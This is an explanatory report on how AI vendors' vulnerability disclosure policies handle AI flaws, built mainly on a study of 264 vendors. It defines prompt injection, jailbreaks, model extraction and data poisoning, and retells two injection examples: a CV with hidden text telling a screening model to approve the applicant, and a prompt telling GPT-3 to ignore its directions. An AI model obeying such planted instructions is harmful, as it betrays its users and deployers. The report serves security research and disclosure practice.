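# Vulnerability disclosure policies of AI vendors: reporting channels, scope rules and omissions

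## What is a vulnerability disclosure policy, and why are AI flaws hard to fit into one?

A vulnerability disclosure policy is a public document in which a company explains how outsiders may report security flaws in its products and what they can expect in return. A typical policy gives an address for reports, lists the products and kinds of flaw the company wants reported, and prohibits certain kinds of testing. Many policies include a promise not to sue people who follow the rules, and some offer money. Software companies developed this practice for programs written by human programmers. AI vendors (companies whose products have substantial AI capabilities) now apply it to systems that learned much of their behavior from data, and it does not fully suit them.

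### How coordinated disclosure works

Vulnerability disclosure policies are based on a procedure called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) traces back about 30 years. The researcher tells the vendor about a flaw privately and publishes only after the vendor has had enough time to deal with it. Under the main alternative, full disclosure, the researcher publishes immediately, which alerts both users and attackers.

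*Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), divides the procedure into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. Suppose a researcher notices that changing one digit in an online shop's web address opens another customer's invoice. She writes to the shop with enough detail for its staff to repeat what she did. They check that the flaw is real and rank it against other reports, a step called triage. Engineers write a fix, and she confirms that it works. Then one or both sides publish an advisory, often with an identifier from the shared Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalog. Where customers run the software themselves, they still have to install the fix. If the shop pays for reports, it pays for those that pass validation.

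In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in the US, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain issued a guide for vendors, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*. They suggest acknowledging a report within two or three business days and stating time frames for repair and publication in the policy. They also warn against long embargoes, since an attacker may find the same flaw independently. Some researchers set their own deadlines. Google's Project Zero team publishes 90 days after it notifies the vendor, or sooner if a fix comes out.

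### Bounties, unpaid programs, contacts and security.txt

A bug bounty program pays for valid reports. Some bounties are private, and only invited researchers can see their rules. An unpaid disclosure program also has a written scope and rules, but it offers only thanks and perhaps some legal protection. A bare security contact is an email address or form with a few lines of text, so the researcher has to guess what the vendor will accept. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a study of 264 AI vendors, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) sorted policies this way, looking first for payment and then for a description of scope and rules.

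A security.txt file points to one of these channels. A company places this short file on its website, with contact details and links to its policy in a standard format that people and software can read. A company may publish one whether it has a large bounty program or only an email inbox.

The abbreviation "VDP" causes some confusion because CISA uses it for the policy document, while Piao and colleagues, like much of the industry, use it for an unpaid program. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, which applies to US civilian federal agencies, treats the reporting channel, the policy and the bounty separately. An agency must be able to receive unsolicited reports before it publishes a policy, and it need not run a bounty.

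### Scope, severity and safe harbor

Scope is the set of products and kinds of flaw that a program accepts. Researchers use it to judge whether a report will count and, often, whether the vendor permits the testing at all. It also saves the vendor's staff from reviewing reports the company doesn't intend to act on. CISA and its partners want scope to be as wide as possible because real attackers ignore such boundaries. They also say that researchers should exploit a flaw only as far as needed to confirm it, and that a policy may forbid planting malware, copying or deleting data, and overloading a service.

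A severity rating grades how much damage a flaw could do. Vendors use it to decide what to repair first, and if payments depend on the rating, researchers can estimate a reward before starting work. Microsoft (2023) added three AI categories to its rating scheme so that outside researchers and its own engineers could discuss the impact of a report in the same terms. One of them, inference manipulation, covers flaws that let someone alter a model's responses to individual requests without changing the model itself. Microsoft's security staff treat the published severity table as a guideline and also consider how easily an attacker could use the flaw.

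Safe harbor is a vendor's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Probing someone else's system can break anti-hacking law even when the researcher means well. In the United States, the usual concerns are the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Under the sample clause in the guide from CISA and its partners, the vendor treats good-faith research as authorized, agrees not to take legal action, and makes the authorization known if a third party sues. The vendor benefits by receiving reports that researchers might otherwise withhold for fear of legal action. But the clause protects only research that complies with the policy, so a researcher who cannot tell what is in scope may be unsure of both legal protection and payment.

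### The AI weaknesses that policies name

Prompt injection exploits the way developers build applications on language models. The developer puts their own instructions and some untrusted text into a single prompt, then relies on the output as if the model had kept the two apart. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the model doesn't keep them apart because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. In *direct prompt injection*, users type the overriding instructions in their own session. For example, a customer might get a shop's assistant to drop the developer's rule that it discuss only orders. In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in content that someone else's AI system later reads. David C's example is a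 job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the recruiter's screening model to approve the application.

A *jailbreak* makes a model produce content that its safety rules forbid, for example when a user presents a dangerous request as fiction and the model answers it. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Jailbreak techniques overlap with direct prompt injection, and a single message can override both the developer's instructions and the safety rules.

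An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model get it wrong. For example, changing a few pixels can make an image classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Microsoft, as quoted by Piao and colleagues, describes the output as "deterministic, but highly unexpected", meaning that the same input gives the same wrong answer each time. Chatbot flaws do not always produce the same result each time.

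Some attacks target information that a model holds. In *model extraction*, an attacker queries a model to obtain its weights or architecture, or to build a working copy. For example, a rival might send a paid service many questions and train its own model on the answers. A taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), cites research that found exact extraction impossible, but the rival may only need a substitute that performs about as well. *Training-data extraction* recovers records that the model memorized, such as a private person's address from a web page in the training set. *Membership inference* only establishes whether a given record was in the training data, but that can be damaging if the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease. One common method relies on training reducing a model's error on its training examples, so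 an unusually low error on a record suggests that it was one of them.

*Data poisoning* happens earlier, when attackers corrupt the data a model learns from. NIST describes attackers who sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to corrupt its spam filter, so that later malicious messages would get through. Some poisoning plants a backdoor, which changes the model's behavior only when a particular trigger appears in the input.

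A model can produce a *hallucination*, a false statement presented as fact, without any attacker. For example, it might cite a court case that never took place.

### Where the procedure strains

Validating a report normally means repeating the researcher's steps and seeing the same result. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so a prompt can produce a forbidden answer once and refusals on the next nine tries. It is unclear whether that counts as a flaw, or how often the answer must appear before it does. A tester can establish whether a server handed over an invoice, but machine learning models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states, according to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Vendors can also change the model behind a product without visibly changing the version, so the behavior may be gone by the time anyone checks. Developers told Longpre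 and colleagues that, to handle a report properly, they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it and where the reporter is located. Most of the 12 reporting systems in the paper's survey collect only the model's name or leave the rest to free text.

Researchers can report AI flaws that are hard to reproduce by stating how often an attack succeeds over many runs. Ordinary software has intermittent faults too. Still, five vendors in the study by Piao and colleagues gave lack of reproducibility as a reason for turning away AI reports.

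Repairing AI flaws is the harder problem. Developers can fix SQL injection, a web flaw in which text typed into a form runs as a database command, by writing queries so that the database engine never interprets the input as an instruction. David C argues that prompt injection may never have an equivalent fix, because nothing inside a language model separates instructions from data. Developers can train the model to favor their instructions, label untrusted text, watch for attacks, and restrict the model's tools. These measures lower the chance of an attack or the damage from it, but they don't remove the weakness. Jailbreaks pose a similar problem, since training against one wording can leave others that work. OpenAI's policy, in the version that Piao and colleagues collected by August 2025, excluded model security issues from its bounty because "they are not standalone vulnerabilities that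 can be fixed directly."

The later phases of disclosure depend on a fix. The researcher in the invoice case waited to publish until customers were safe, but there may be no such date for a jailbreak. Brundage and colleagues anticipated this problem in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They asked what would count as "patching" an AI system, and whether people should assume such systems are so vulnerable that private disclosure serves no purpose.

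One attack may also work on models from several companies. According to Longpre and colleagues, recipients of a flaw report do not pass it on by default, so the person who found the flaw has to notify each affected company separately.

AI can also cause harm without a breach of security. Security engineers traditionally protect confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody tampers with data or systems) and availability (the service keeps running). An invented court case or a biased answer can hurt someone without compromising any of these. Amazon's policy, as Piao and colleagues quote it, describes such problems as having "no clear application security impact." Longpre and colleagues cover them with a broader term, *flaw*, which means conditions that allow a violation of any explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. They define *hazard* and *vulnerability*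 in the same words, as conditions that may lead to an incident, and distinguish them only by which profession uses each term.

### Do AI flaws need rules of their own?

Piao and colleagues describe two positions. Under the first, whether a flaw is a vulnerability depends on its outcome. A command that leaks sensitive data qualifies whether it exploits a database or a language model, so the old policies already cover it. The practice of Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, supports this position. Its policy did not mention AI vulnerabilities when the study examined it, yet the company had patched a flaw in which prompt injection led its agent to run arbitrary code. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues add in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) that attackers take the path of least resistance, whether it runs through a model or through ordinary code. Secure components can fail in combination, and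 sound controls can make a secure system out of insecure parts. On this view, separate disclosure centers and bounties for AI would split work that belongs together.

People who hold this position can be fairly relaxed about hallucinations and offensive text. Piao and colleagues compare AI products to spell-checkers, noting that nobody expects a spell-checker's maker to stop it from correcting the grammar of abusive messages. They suggest that, on this view, the expectation that a vendor will prevent such harms is new with AI.

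The other position is that AI flaws need their own rules, because they exploit patterns learned from data and generative abilities that traditional threat models left out. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee propose a parallel process, coordinated flaw disclosure, partly because the existing system offered so little precedent. In 2024 they could point to two machine-learning entries in the CVE catalog. When the security firm Skylight Cyber found a way around Cylance's malware detector, CERT/CC published a note on the flaw, but it received no CVE number. Several vendors also direct AI reports to a separate address, which gives this position some support. Piao and colleagues guess that different staff may have to handle these reports, perhaps people who retrain models rather than people who patch code.

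David C's article on the database comparison is less one-sided than its title suggests. He classifies prompt injection as an application vulnerability, which supports those who judge a flaw by its outcome, but he calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it encourages developers to expect a complete fix. Someone could accept that a leak counts as a vulnerability whatever its cause and still want a policy to say how often an attack must succeed, what counts as a repair, and when the researcher may publish. However, Piao and colleagues point out that conventional software has never been fully securable either, yet disclosure practices developed around it.

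Piao and colleagues found that most vendors in their study do not mention AI in their policies, and they take this as a sign that most vendors think the existing rules suffice. The omission is weak evidence, since a company that had never considered the matter would also leave AI out of its policy. The researchers do not tell these vendors to state their position on AI flaws, and say that answering the question would take a qualitative study involving the vendors.

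## How many AI vendors take reports, and how many mention AI?

Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied 264 AI vendors and found that, in August 2025, 64% had a public channel for reporting flaws and 18% had a policy that mentioned AI. They revised their early draft, *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, in January 2026 and published it with the same figures under a new title at that year's USENIX Security, a leading academic conference.

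### Choosing the companies and finding their policies

This count depends on which companies it includes. Because many firms advertise "AI" in products that make little use of it, Piao and colleagues used product lists from Gartner, a market research firm, instead of companies' own descriptions. Gartner's customers consult these lists when buying software. Gartner reviews the lists continually and lets companies contest their exclusion.

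The researchers used nine of Gartner's AI categories. Three cover generative AI model providers, apps and engineering tools. The other six are code assistants, conversational AI platforms, data science and machine learning platforms, AI and data analytics services, AI applications for IT service, and AI-augmented software testing tools. The researchers excluded generative AI consulting because consultants have little influence on product security.

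A company with products in several categories counts once, under its most central category. For example, a company that offers a foundation model (a large model that other products can build on) counts as a model provider even if it also sells a code assistant. The list includes OpenAI, Google, Meta, Apple, DeepSeek and Huawei, as well as companies better known for something else, such as the travel site Tripadvisor. Each company has equal weight, so the percentages don't measure how many people use products from vendors with good policies.

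Gartner's lists favor established products, so they may miss small vendors that put someone else's model into a simple app. Piao and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that such vendors have not yet addressed AI flaws in their policies. If so, the share of policies that mention AI is probably lower across the industry than in the study.

The researchers looked for each company's policy in security.txt files on Firebounty, on the bounty platforms HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr, and through web searches. They then checked the company's own website for anything they had missed. They found a reporting channel at 168 companies and collected the policy text from each.

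Piao and colleagues found no reporting channel at the other 96 companies. Two of these may have shut down, since their websites did not load. The researchers acknowledge that their search may have missed channels at others, but expect that anyone with a flaw to report would have similar trouble finding them. That reply is fair if the question is what outsiders can use, but the search is weaker evidence of how many of the 96 would deal with a report that reached them some other way.

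The researchers then divided the 168 documents into 1,011 parts by function, such as scope, rewards and legal terms. While checking this work by hand, they identified 48 companies whose policies explicitly mentioned AI. They extracted 422 passages on AI from those policies and labeled each by theme, such as a reason for rejecting a flaw or an invitation to send reports.

Labeling of this kind involves judgment, so two of the researchers independently labeled the same 100 passages, chosen at random. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two people would produce by chance:

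κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two coders reached a kappa of 0.816, which is high. A kappa of 0 means that coders agreed no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agreed. If chance alone would have produced agreement on 30 of the 100 passages, for instance, their score would mean that they agreed on about 87. They discussed their differences and refined the labels, then one of them labeled the remaining 322 passages alone.

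The kappa score supports the study's findings on the content of AI rules, but not the 64% and 18% figures, which depend on the search for policies and the manual check for mentions of AI. Readers can check those figures because the researchers published their list of vendors and the policy texts they collected.

### Reporting channels

The 96 companies without a channel make up 36% of the sample. About a quarter of them publish a security statement or a "trust center", web pages describing the company's internal security, privacy and compliance practices. The rest, about 27% of the sample, offer neither a channel nor any public security information. They may still test their products themselves or hire outside testers, but a stranger who finds a flaw has no obvious place to report it.

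Bug bounty programs are the most common channel. About 105 companies, or 40%, have one. Many host theirs on a platform such as HackerOne, while 35 companies, mostly larger ones, run their own. Ten vendors have private programs. Piao and colleagues could not tell what these accept, and they may have missed others that leave no public trace.

About 42 companies, or 16%, run unpaid disclosure programs. Another 21, or 8%, give an email address or similar contact but have no formal process. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies with no channel publish at least an email address for bug reports. They also suggest that vendors with unpaid programs consider paying researchers for their time.

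The 2025 draft compares the 64% of AI vendors that have any reporting channel with the 72% of Fortune 100 companies (the largest in the United States by revenue) that it says run bug bounties, a gap of 8 percentage points. If the Fortune 100 figure covers only bounties, the closer comparison is with the 40% of AI vendors that run one, and the gap is 32 points. The researchers think the difference is probably because many AI vendors are young companies that put growth first.

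The share of vendors without a reporting channel also varies widely by category. Only 8% of model providers had no channel, compared with 68% of companies selling data science and machine learning platforms, the highest share of any category. Piao and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, since such platforms may be harder for attackers to reach than a chatbot that anyone can open in a browser. Limited access does lower the risk, but it doesn't help a customer who notices a flaw and wants to report it.

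### Policies that mention AI

The 48 vendors whose policies mention AI make up 18% of the sample and 29% of those with a reporting channel. The 29% figure is more useful for judging how policies are written, because a vendor without a policy has nowhere to mention AI.

Another 24% of the sample describe conventional software flaws but don't mention AI. The remaining 22% don't clearly describe any kind of flaw. Some of these vendors run an unpaid program and barely describe its scope. Others offer only a contact address, so the absence of AI from their policies means little.

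A policy counts as mentioning AI even if it only lists an AI product among the things researchers may test and has no rules about AI flaws. A policy that excludes an AI product from the program also counts. The 18% therefore includes every vendor that addresses AI at all, including some that want no reports about it.

Model providers mention AI most often, at 48%, compared with roughly one in six of the other vendors. Piao and colleagues suggest the difference may reflect who controls the model. Many applications send their users' requests to another company's model, and the application's maker may be unable to change how it behaves. The person reporting a flaw often can't tell which model the application uses. The researchers want application vendors either to forward relevant reports to the model provider or to name the AI services they depend on and direct people to those companies' policies.

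Experience with disclosure may also explain part of the difference. Model providers tend to have more complete policies, and across the sample, companies with more complete policies are more likely to mention AI. A company that has dealt with outside researchers for years has had more chances to revise its rules. The study does not separate the effect of experience from the effect of owning a model.

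Even among model providers, 44% had a reporting channel in August 2025 but did not mention AI in its rules. Among vendors of generative AI engineering tools, 37% described only conventional flaws, the highest share of any category. These companies work directly with generative AI, so they had probably heard of prompt injection.

### Three profiles of vendor

Piao and colleagues sorted all 264 vendors into three profiles, each with subtypes.

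| Profile | Subtype | Vendors | How the vendor treats AI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive (46) | Active supporter | 9 | Invites AI reports and gives detailed guidance |
| | Integrationist | 29 | Adds AI products or flaws to its ordinary policy |
| | Back channel | 8 | Offers no reward, but gives another address or form |
| Silent (115) | Self-hosted | 66 | Has a policy that leaves AI out |
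| | Platform-hosted | 49 | Leaves AI out, but uses a platform whose report form has AI categories |
| Restrictive (103) | No channel | 96 | Has no public way to report any flaw |
| | Excluded | 7 | Refuses AI reports in its policy |

The 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse AI reports add up to 53, but only 48 policies mention AI. The study does not explain the discrepancy. If the seven refusals are among the 48, then 41 vendors tell researchers where to report AI flaws. This makes little difference to the share, since 41 vendors are 16% of the sample and 46 are 17%.

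The nine active supporters are Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic, Mozilla, the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the workplace software company Atlassian, and two travel companies, Priceline and Skyscanner. All nine name the AI products or components that researchers may test. Eight describe the flaws they want reported or give examples. Seven explicitly encourage AI reports, and four allow for attacks that nobody has yet described. Hugging Face, for instance, says its list of categories is not exhaustive.

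Most of these vendors have also changed how they handle reports. Five run a dedicated channel for AI, and three keep a separate track within their existing program. Google has a reward program specifically for reports of abuse. Five vendors publish testing guides, and Skyscanner supplies a sample query for researchers testing its AI for bias. Two have rules about researchers' own use of AI, such as requiring them to disclose that AI helped create a report.

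Active supporters still reject many AI flaws. Unlike other vendors, they give reasons and allow exceptions, so a researcher has some chance of predicting the outcome. Five of them may accept an otherwise excluded flaw if the reporter demonstrates harm. Priceline reviews AI reports case by case and pays for flaws that someone could exploit "in a meaningful way."

The 29 integrationists, who include Amazon, Apple, Adobe, Nvidia and the code-hosting company GitLab, mostly extend existing lists. Twenty-one list the AI products in scope, and 12 list the kinds of AI flaw they accept. Glean, which makes workplace search software, names data exfiltration (getting data out without permission) and insecure output handling as eligible attacks on language models but describes neither in more detail. Nine integrationists list exclusions with little or no explanation, and only two offer testing guides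 written for AI.

A short list may be enough for conventional flaws. An experienced researcher doesn't need a tutorial to recognize, for example, that an AI product lets one customer read another's files. The lists work less well for terms such as "model safety issues", which four vendors use or approximate. A researcher could take that phrase to cover anything from a stolen model to a rude reply. Because integrationists have no separate AI program or reward scale, the researcher also can't tell how the company will judge such a report or what it might pay.

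The eight back-channel vendors included OpenAI, Dropbox, the model provider Cohere, the design company Canva and GitHub. They generally did not treat AI issues as security vulnerabilities, but they took reports of them elsewhere, such as through an online form, a button in the app or a safety team's email address. They offered no reward for these reports. The browser maker Brave did not count "AI misuse" or problems with models as valid vulnerabilities.

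Vendors labelled "proactive" therefore treat reports very differently. A researcher who reported the same flaw to two proactive vendors might earn a bounty from one and receive nothing for filling in the other's feedback form. Excluding the back-channel group leaves 38 vendors, or 14% of the sample, that handled AI flaws within their formal disclosure programs.

### Why silence is not refusal

Nearly all of the 39% of vendors classed as "restrictive" are in that category because they have no channel for reporting any kind of flaw. Only seven companies, about 4% of those with a channel, had a policy that excluded AI reports. Tripadvisor declared attacks on its AI systems ineligible, and the shopping site Skroutz excluded its AI chatbot. The digital bank Nubank described applications based on language models as only "temporarily out of scope", so its exclusion may not last.

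Another 115 vendors accept reports under policies that don't mention AI. Nothing in these policies excludes AI, so an AI flaw can still qualify under their general rules. Cursor, one of these vendors, had patched a prompt injection flaw. The group also includes Huawei, Intel, Samsung and Zoom.

Researchers have slightly more guidance when reporting to the 49 vendors whose policies are on bounty platforms. HackerOne and Bugcrowd have added the main risks of language model applications, as listed by the security nonprofit OWASP, to the categories researchers choose from when they submit a report. A researcher can therefore label a report as prompt injection even if the vendor's policy never uses the term. But the platform chose these categories, and the vendor may still reject the report as out of scope.

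The vendor can lose reports because of this uncertainty. Established researchers might ask whether an AI flaw would qualify, but others may move on to a company with clearer rules. The study looked only at documents, so it can't show how often researchers move on, or how often vendors whose policies don't mention AI accept reports of AI flaws.

A vendor can remove much of the doubt with very little text. Asana, which makes project management software, has a one-sentence note on prompt injection in its bounty rules. Asana will consider such reports if manipulating the AI has a measurable effect on the company's security, but manipulating the model alone is not enough. People can disagree over what counts as measurable, but a researcher who has only changed how the assistant talks can see that there is no point in reporting it.

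### How policies changed, from 2018 to August 2025

Piao and colleagues also traced how the policies of vendors that mentioned AI had changed over time. They compared old copies in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine and read the change logs that bounty platforms keep. For two companies with no archived pages, they relied on public announcements. They recorded 205 changes to AI-related rules at 46 vendors.

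The earliest mention of AI was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor removed its AI product from the scope of its bounty program. Few other vendors mentioned AI for the next several years. Those that first did so in this period included Coveo, which makes search software, in 2021, and Dropbox and the messaging company Sendbird in 2022. Most of the AI-related changes in 2021 and 2022 added AI products to the scope or removed them.

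The pace picked up in 2023, when seven companies changed their AI rules. Five of them began accepting AI reports or explicitly extended their programs to cover AI products. In October, Google (2023) published criteria for AI reports, which covered theft of a confidential model's architecture or weights. Microsoft (2023) announced an AI bounty program the same month, after running an AI security research challenge for invited researchers and adding AI to its severity ratings. Four companies also wrote exclusions that year for issues such as chatbots wandering off topic or users getting a model to reveal its prompt.

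At least 20 companies changed their disclosure policies in 2024, and 13 of them explicitly added AI vulnerabilities to the reports they accept. Nine refined existing rules, for example by writing documentation for testers or setting payments for particular issues. More than 15 companies changed their policies in the first eight months of 2025, including seven that had not addressed AI vulnerabilities before.

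More than 57% of the recorded changes concerned scope or the kinds of flaw that qualify. Additions made up 38% of the total and exclusions 19%. Companies usually decided first which products people could test. They tended to add reward rules and definitions of particular flaws later, presumably once staff had seen some reports. Microsoft revised its AI rules more often than any other vendor, mainly to adjust how it evaluates and pays for findings.

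Piao and colleagues traced only companies whose policies mentioned AI in 2025, so a vendor that had added a rule and later deleted it would not appear in this history. An archived copy shows that a rule was in place by a certain date, but the company may have introduced it earlier.

The record probably understates early activity as well. By August 2021, Microsoft, Nvidia and Twitter were hosting bounty programs specifically for AI, according to *Why Microsoft and Twitter are turning to bug bounties* (Vanian, 2021). The study names none of the three among its vendors for 2021 or 2022. Twitter's program covered the algorithm that cropped users' photos. Longpre and colleagues give it as an early example of a bias bounty, which rewards people for finding unfair treatment of particular groups. A company can run a program like this without changing its permanent disclosure policy, and the study's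 method would then miss it.

### Did policies lag behind research and incidents?

Academic work on the security of machine learning is much older than any of these rules. Barreno and colleagues asked in 2006 whether machine learning could be secure. Tramèr and colleagues published the first academic model extraction attack in 2016. Piao and colleagues found that Google and Microsoft were the first vendors to state that model extraction attacks were in scope, in 2023.

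Vendors reacted faster to attacks on chatbots. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, discussed examples that Riley Goodside had posted the day before, on September 11. In one, Goodside asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore the directions and write a taunt instead, and GPT-3 wrote the taunt. Jailbreaks and prompt injection became popular subjects on social media after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. In 2023 vendors were already writing exclusions for prompt extraction and off-topic replies.

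The difference is understandable because model extraction began as a specialist technique, and the victim was usually the company that owned the model. Anyone with access to a chatbot could try to make it ignore its instructions and post a screenshot of the result. Vendors that had just released chatbots therefore had an immediate reason to decide which of these results they wanted reported as bugs.

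To study real-world harm, Piao and colleagues used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures submitted by journalists, users and researchers. In December 2024 it contained 1,130 incidents, 320 of which involved vendors whose policies mention AI. Public reports of AI incidents go back to at least 2012, six years before Tripadvisor's exclusion.

The researchers also compared growth in the three bodies of material and describe it as steep in each. The years 2023 and 2024 account for 45% of the incidents, 46% of the academic papers and 70% of the mentions of AI in disclosure policies, but these percentages are hard to compare because the periods differ. The papers came from four security conferences between 2020 and 2024, so even with no growth, 40% of them would fall in 2023 and 2024. The policy changes run from December 2018 to August 2025, and a constant rate would put only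 about 30% in those two years. The surge in policy changes is therefore clear, while the figure for papers suggests only modest growth.

Vendors' written policies lagged, then, but it is harder to say whether vendors were slow to act. A company could have accepted a report of stolen data from an AI system in 2019 under its ordinary rules, and the study would not detect this until the company added the word "AI". The study would also miss internal testing and private bounties. Piao and colleagues say that the lag is not necessarily an oversight.

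The incidents are only a rough guide to what disclosure policies should have covered. The database relies heavily on news coverage, so it overrepresents events that attract attention, such as a viral fake image, and may miss security flaws that companies fix quietly. Many of the recorded incidents also involve false or offensive content, which most disclosure programs were not designed to handle.

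### What has changed since August 2025

The study's description of OpenAI is out of date. Piao and colleagues placed OpenAI in the back-channel group, which offered no reward for AI issues. On March 25, 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for certain AI abuse and safety risks, including some that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. General jailbreaks remain out of scope. With a separate program and specific rules for AI, OpenAI now more closely resembles the study's active supporters. Because both groups belong to the proactive profile, the number of vendors in that profile and the number that mention AI stay the same.

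Adobe may also have moved out of the category the study gave it, integrationist, which means a vendor that adds AI to its ordinary rules without much guidance. In an undated post, Adobe announced an expanded bounty and an updated policy meant to give researchers a clear framework for testing prompt injection, data leaks and model behavior. It also planned to extend its AI coverage from web applications to mobile and desktop products.

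Changes at two well-known companies are weak evidence about the other 262, and work published in 2026 still relies on the August 2025 figures. Piao and colleagues repeated the 64% and 18% on a conference poster in June. That month, Longpre and colleagues cited the study for their account of how vendors handle reports.

The share of vendors that mention AI has probably risen since then. Seven companies addressed AI vulnerabilities for the first time in the first eight months of 2025. At that rate, about 13 more would have done so by the end of November 2026, bringing the share to roughly 23%.

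## Which AI weaknesses do the policies accept, reject and pay for?

AI vendors' policies consistently invite reports of unauthorized access to data, but they differ on whether to accept reports of harmful or false model output. Piao and colleagues read the 48 policies that mentioned AI in August 2025 and recorded whether each policy put the AI weaknesses it named in or out of scope. Their table contains 140 mentions, 94 in scope and 46 out of scope.

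### In scope and out of scope

The researchers sorted the weaknesses into three groups. System flaws are those that policies describe by their damage to security, such as access to another customer's data, without naming an AI attack. Model flaws involve attacks on the model itself, such as data poisoning. Feature flaws concern what a generative product does in use, mostly the content it produces.

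The eligibility rate is the share of mentions that place a weakness in scope:

eligibility rate = in-scope mentions / (in-scope mentions + out-of-scope mentions)

Prompt injection has 10 in-scope mentions and 4 out-of-scope mentions, so its rate is 10/14, or 71%. Policies that never mention a weakness do not affect its rate. The 100% for data access therefore means that all nine mentions were in scope, not that all 48 vendors explicitly invite such reports.

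| Group | Weakness | In scope | Out of scope | Eligibility rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Data access | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| | Authorization | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| | Authentication | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| | System integrity | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| | Supply chain | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| | Resource consumption | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| | All system flaws | 29 | 3 | 91% |
| Model | Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| | Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
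| | Inference attacks | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| | Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| | Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| | Data leakage | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| | Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| | All model flaws | 40 | 18 | 69% |
| Feature | Policy violations | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| | Information disclosure | 7 | 2 | 78% |
| | Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| | Other | 3 | 4 | 43% |
| | Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |
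| | All feature flaws | 25 | 25 | 50% |

An authorization flaw lets people do things their accounts should not allow, and an authentication flaw lets them pass as someone else. Supply-chain flaws enter through third-party components. For example, a malicious model file can run code on the computer that opens it.

The paper's text differs from its table in a few places. The text gives both 45% and 42% for harmful output, and both 17% and 14% for hallucination. The counts in the table give 45% and 14%. The text also gives 138 weaknesses, but the table's rows add up to 140. These differences are too small to affect the argument.

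### Why a data leak qualifies and a bad answer often does not

Security staff already know how to judge a system flaw. For example, if one customer can read another's files, confidentiality has failed. Some vendors use the same test for attacks on models. Piao and colleagues quote a rule that one type of report qualifies only if the model's output changes a victim's account or data.

Harmful output is harder to verify than a stolen file because someone has to judge the reply. Priceline defines harmful output as "harmful, inappropriate, or misleading responses", and reasonable people can disagree about whether a given reply was inappropriate.

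The security property a flaw breaks seems to matter more than the group it belongs to. Information disclosure is a feature flaw because it happens when a product reveals something through unexpected behavior, but it also breaks confidentiality. Vendors accept it in seven of nine mentions, compared with 18 of 41 (44%) for the other feature flaws. Policy violations fit this explanation less well. The researchers group them with toxic or misleading output when comparing policies with incidents, yet four of the five mentions of policy violations are in scope.

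Who a model flaw harms also affects whether vendors accept reports of it. Piao and colleagues suggest that vendors welcome reports of model extraction because their own intellectual property is at risk. Jailbreaking accounts for 8 of the 18 exclusions for model flaws, and without it the eligibility rate would be 79%. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot often affects only their own conversation, so the vendor may see no victim.

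The researchers also observe that vendors are more likely to exclude weaknesses defined by "buzzwords", such as jailbreaking. That explanation is less convincing, because prompt injection is just as much a buzzword and vendors accept it in 10 of 14 mentions.

Hallucinations make vulnerability reports harder to assess because a model can invent evidence of a breach. An earlier version of OpenAI's bounty rules, from when its top reward was $20,000, listed examples such as getting the model to pretend to reveal secrets, or to pretend to be a computer and run code. The resulting text may look like a password or the output of a hacked server, but the model made it up. The rules excluded issues with the content of prompts and responses unless they had a further security impact that OpenAI could verify directly.

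That exception shows why the rows of the table overlap. If a researcher uses prompt injection to make an assistant hand over another customer's files, one policy would cover this under prompt injection and another under data access. A vendor that excludes jailbreaks may still want to know about one that exposes customer records. A report is usually most likely to be accepted if it demonstrates the leak and describes the AI technique as the means.

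The pattern also partly reflects how vendors write their policies. A vendor writes an exclusion when it expects, or has already received, many reports that it can't use. It has little reason to exclude unauthorized access. Weaknesses that anyone with a chatbot can produce are therefore more likely to be excluded, which lowers their eligibility rate even if most vendors have no firm view on them.

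The mix of companies may also explain part of the gap in acceptance between system flaws and feature flaws. Model providers account for 79% of the mentions of system flaws but only 56% of the mentions of feature flaws. The study doesn't compare acceptance of the two kinds of flaw within a single type of vendor.

### How uncertain the rates are

Most of the rates rest on about ten mentions or fewer. A 95% Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion from a small sample. For an observed share p among n mentions, it is

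[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

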